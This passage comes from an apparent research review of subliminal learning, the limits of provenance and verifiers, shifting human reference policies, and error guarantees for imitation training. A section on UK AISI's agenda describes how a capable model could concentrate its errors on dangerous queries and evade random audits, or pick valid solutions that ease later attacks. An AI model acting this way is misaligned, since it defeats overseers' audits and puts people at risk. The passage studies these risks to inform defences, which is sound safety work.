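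Other experiments show that the effect is common but uneven. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found it in all eight new training tasks it tried, though in summarisation a preference for whales transferred almost completely and one for giraffes not at all. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026), a replication, trained a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump. The model then named him in about 78 percent of answers about politicians, compared with 0.06 percent for a copy trained on ordinary numbers. Some animals became less popular after training meant to promote them, and the Ministral model showed almost no effect at all.

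Two studies suggest that the effect depends heavily on how researchers train the student. Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on instead of changing all of a model's parameters. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that transfer peaked with a medium-sized add-on and disappeared when they trained all the parameters.

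In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) also found transfer only with low-rank training. They trace it mainly to a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activations. The teacher's system prompt acts much like such a vector, and the student learns a similar one. Across 16 animals, transfer was strongest for those where adding the teacher's vector directly to an untrained model changed its preferences most. Vectors from one model were also of little use for predicting another model's outputs, which fits the theorem's assumption that teacher and student share a starting point.

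These results make subliminal learning less alarming for a laboratory that retrains all of a model's parameters, but they don't rule it out. The digit classifier acquired its teacher's skill even though all of its parameters were trained. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the GPT-4.1 nano result isn't evidence either way.

If a model trains on samples from an identical copy, the teacher's displacement d is zero, and the theorem predicts no new trait. The risk arises when the teacher differs from the student. For example, a developer might train a model with rewards, then use its answers to retrain an earlier version. The two versions share a starting point, and training on the answers could pass on some effects of the rewards that no filter is designed to detect.

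#### What this means for provenance, calibration and verifiers

Provenance labels usually record whether a person or a model wrote a text, but subliminal learning makes it useful to know which model wrote it and under what instructions. A developer can record this for text from its own systems but often can't recover it afterwards. When van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish numbers generated by a teacher model that loved pandas from ordinary ones, it scored 0.53, where 0.50 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gisler, He and Qiu suggest tracking where data came from and testing the generating model directly for unwanted traits. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* describes a method that identifies and prevents trait transfer without harming performance on the training task. Shuffling the numbers within each response also destroys the signal, according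 to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), but a developer can't do the same to the words of an explanation without making it unreadable.

Taori and Hashimoto's bound on bias growth assumes that a retrained model is calibrated, meaning that it reproduces the frequencies in its training data to within a small error. A developer can check this for number lists by comparing the student's numbers with the teacher's. That check would miss a jump from 0.06 to 78 percent in answers about politicians, because the training data contain no such questions. The bound therefore covers only the kinds of query on which someone has measured calibration.

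A verifier may check even less than its users assume. In the replication, van der Weijden and colleagues also had teachers continue chess games, and their filter checked only that the moves were in valid notation, so illegal moves could pass. In preliminary tests, even a model with an ordinary prompt rarely produced fully legal continuations. An answer key for mathematics is much more reliable, but it also doesn't show how the model will behave on other questions.

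### People who write with models

Every measure of a model's distance from the human policy assumes that this policy stays the same from one round to the next. But people increasingly write with models. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic (2026) says that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This self-reported figure doesn't show how closely people directed or corrected the work.

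A developer might collect such code as an example of how professional programmers work. If programmers reviewed the code, it shows what they accept, which can differ a good deal from what they would write alone. A programmer may approve a long, heavily commented function that works, even though they would have written a short one. A model that imitates this code becomes more like programmers who work with Claude and possibly less like programmers who work alone.

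A moving reference also weakens any limit defined relative to it. Suppose each new model may do something at most 1.1 times as often as people currently do, and people then close half of the gap between their habits and the model's. If each model always goes up to its limit, the human rate rises by 5 percent per round. After ten rounds, the human rate is 1.63 times the original, and the next model may reach 1.79 times the original human rate, even though every model has stayed within its limit. If people copied the model fully, the human rate after ten rounds would be 2.59 times the original, the same as when each model's reference is the previous model.

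A developer can keep the reference fixed by using only text from before language models were common. That text is fairly certain to be human-written, and later habits can't change it. But it contains no answers to questions about newer software or recent events, so the developer has nothing to compare the model with on those questions. People's habits would also have changed without language models, and a developer may want a model to follow some of those changes. The choice between old and current human behaviour depends partly on what the limit is meant to protect.

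Buying new data doesn't avoid the problem, since some crowdworkers appear to submit model-written answers. It's also unclear how much people's unaided writing changes after they read model text.

### Errors that fall where they matter most

Even if every other assumption held, most guarantees for imitation would limit only the average error rate. That may not be enough, according to the research agenda of the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The team wants proofs that a training method produces honest systems if it has enough resources, such as good human data and training time. Such proofs usually guarantee success in a fraction 1 − ε of cases, where ε is a small error rate. Standard learning theory treats the failures as scattered at random among the queries, but in the team's worst case, a capable model controls which queries it fails on.

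Suppose a model answers a million queries, 100 of which are dangerous to get wrong, and a theorem limits its error rate to one in 1,000. That limit allows 1,000 errors. If they fall at random, an average of 0.1 will fall on dangerous queries. But if the model erred selectively, it could get all 100 dangerous queries wrong and everything else right. Its error rate would then be one in 10,000, a tenth of the limit. An auditor who checked 1,000 random answers would have only about a 10 percent chance of finding any of these errors.

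A limit on the probability ratio for every query would prevent this. If people make a certain mistake on a dangerous query once in 10,000 times, and the ratio is at most 10, the model makes it at most once in 1,000 times on that query, however its errors are distributed across other queries. A limit on total variation distance averaged over queries gives no such protection. This is a strong argument for ratio limits, although developers can't check them against people.

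Errors can also cluster under particular prompts without any strategy. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on number lists from a teacher model that favoured wolves, using a system prompt that described the Qwen model as ChatGPT. When tested with the same system prompt, the trained model mentioned wolves in 97.9 percent of its answers about favourite animals, compared with only 13.0 percent with an empty system prompt. A tester who used only the empty prompt would have missed nearly all of the change, and developers rarely know every prompt that users will write.

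UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a list of open research problems, asks whether developers can restrict what a system can do in the remaining ε cases. One idea is to correct the model while it is in use by checking its proposed actions before it takes them. Another is to let a system decline questions when it is unsure, but the difficult cases may then drop out of its training. The alignment team's agenda also suggests averaging over many outputs so that no single response decides anything. This would help only if the errors in those outputs were not coordinated.

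A model can also act strategically while answering correctly. Many programs may solve the same task, and the model could choose one that makes a later attack easier. The team would like a method that chooses among valid solutions with the right kind of randomness, and lists KL-penalised reinforcement learning as one candidate to test. One way to limit such choices would be to have the model produce valid solutions in the same proportions as people do, if the developer could estimate those proportions.

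No experiment described here shows a model deliberately placing its errors in this way. But an average error rate would not distinguish such a model from one whose errors are random.

### The assumptions compared

"Holds in part" means that an assumption is reasonable for some kinds of training or data and not for others.

| Assumption | Can it be measured? | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
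| Fresh human data in later rounds | Partly: developers can count what they collect, but not the model text hidden in it | Without any, perplexity reached 1.46 and 2.13 times the controls' in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*; crowdworkers sometimes submit model text | Holds in part |
| Labelled provenance | Yes for a developer's own outputs, not reliably for web text | About 24 percent of web pages contain AI text; a classifier barely separated trait-carrying numbers from ordinary ones (van der Weijden and colleagues) | Holds in part |
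| Calibration | Yes, for a chosen statistic and kind of query | Training on numbers changed answers about politicians from 0.06 to 78 percent (van der Weijden and colleagues) | Holds in part |
| Realisability | No | Nobody knows the lowest possible loss on human text; an exact match is very unlikely | Unknown |
| Query-only reward | Yes | Developers reward correct answers above wrong ones | Fails |
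| Query-and-answer reward with independent queries | Yes | Fits single mathematics problems, but not conversations or agents whose actions change the next context | Holds in part |
| Limited per-step ratio to people | No, only relative to a reference model | DeepSeek replaced its reference during training, and DeepTool gives the penalty no weight | Unknown |
| Reliable verifier | Yes where an answer key exists, otherwise with difficulty | Answer keys catch wrong results; traits passed through strict checks of meaning (Gisler and colleagues) | Holds in part |
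| Human policy that stays fixed | Partly | Anthropic says Claude wrote over 80 percent of its merged code in May 2026 | Fails |
| Errors that fall at random | Only where testers know which queries and prompts matter | A trait appeared in 97.9 percent of answers under one prompt and 13.0 percent under another (Nief and colleagues) | Unknown |
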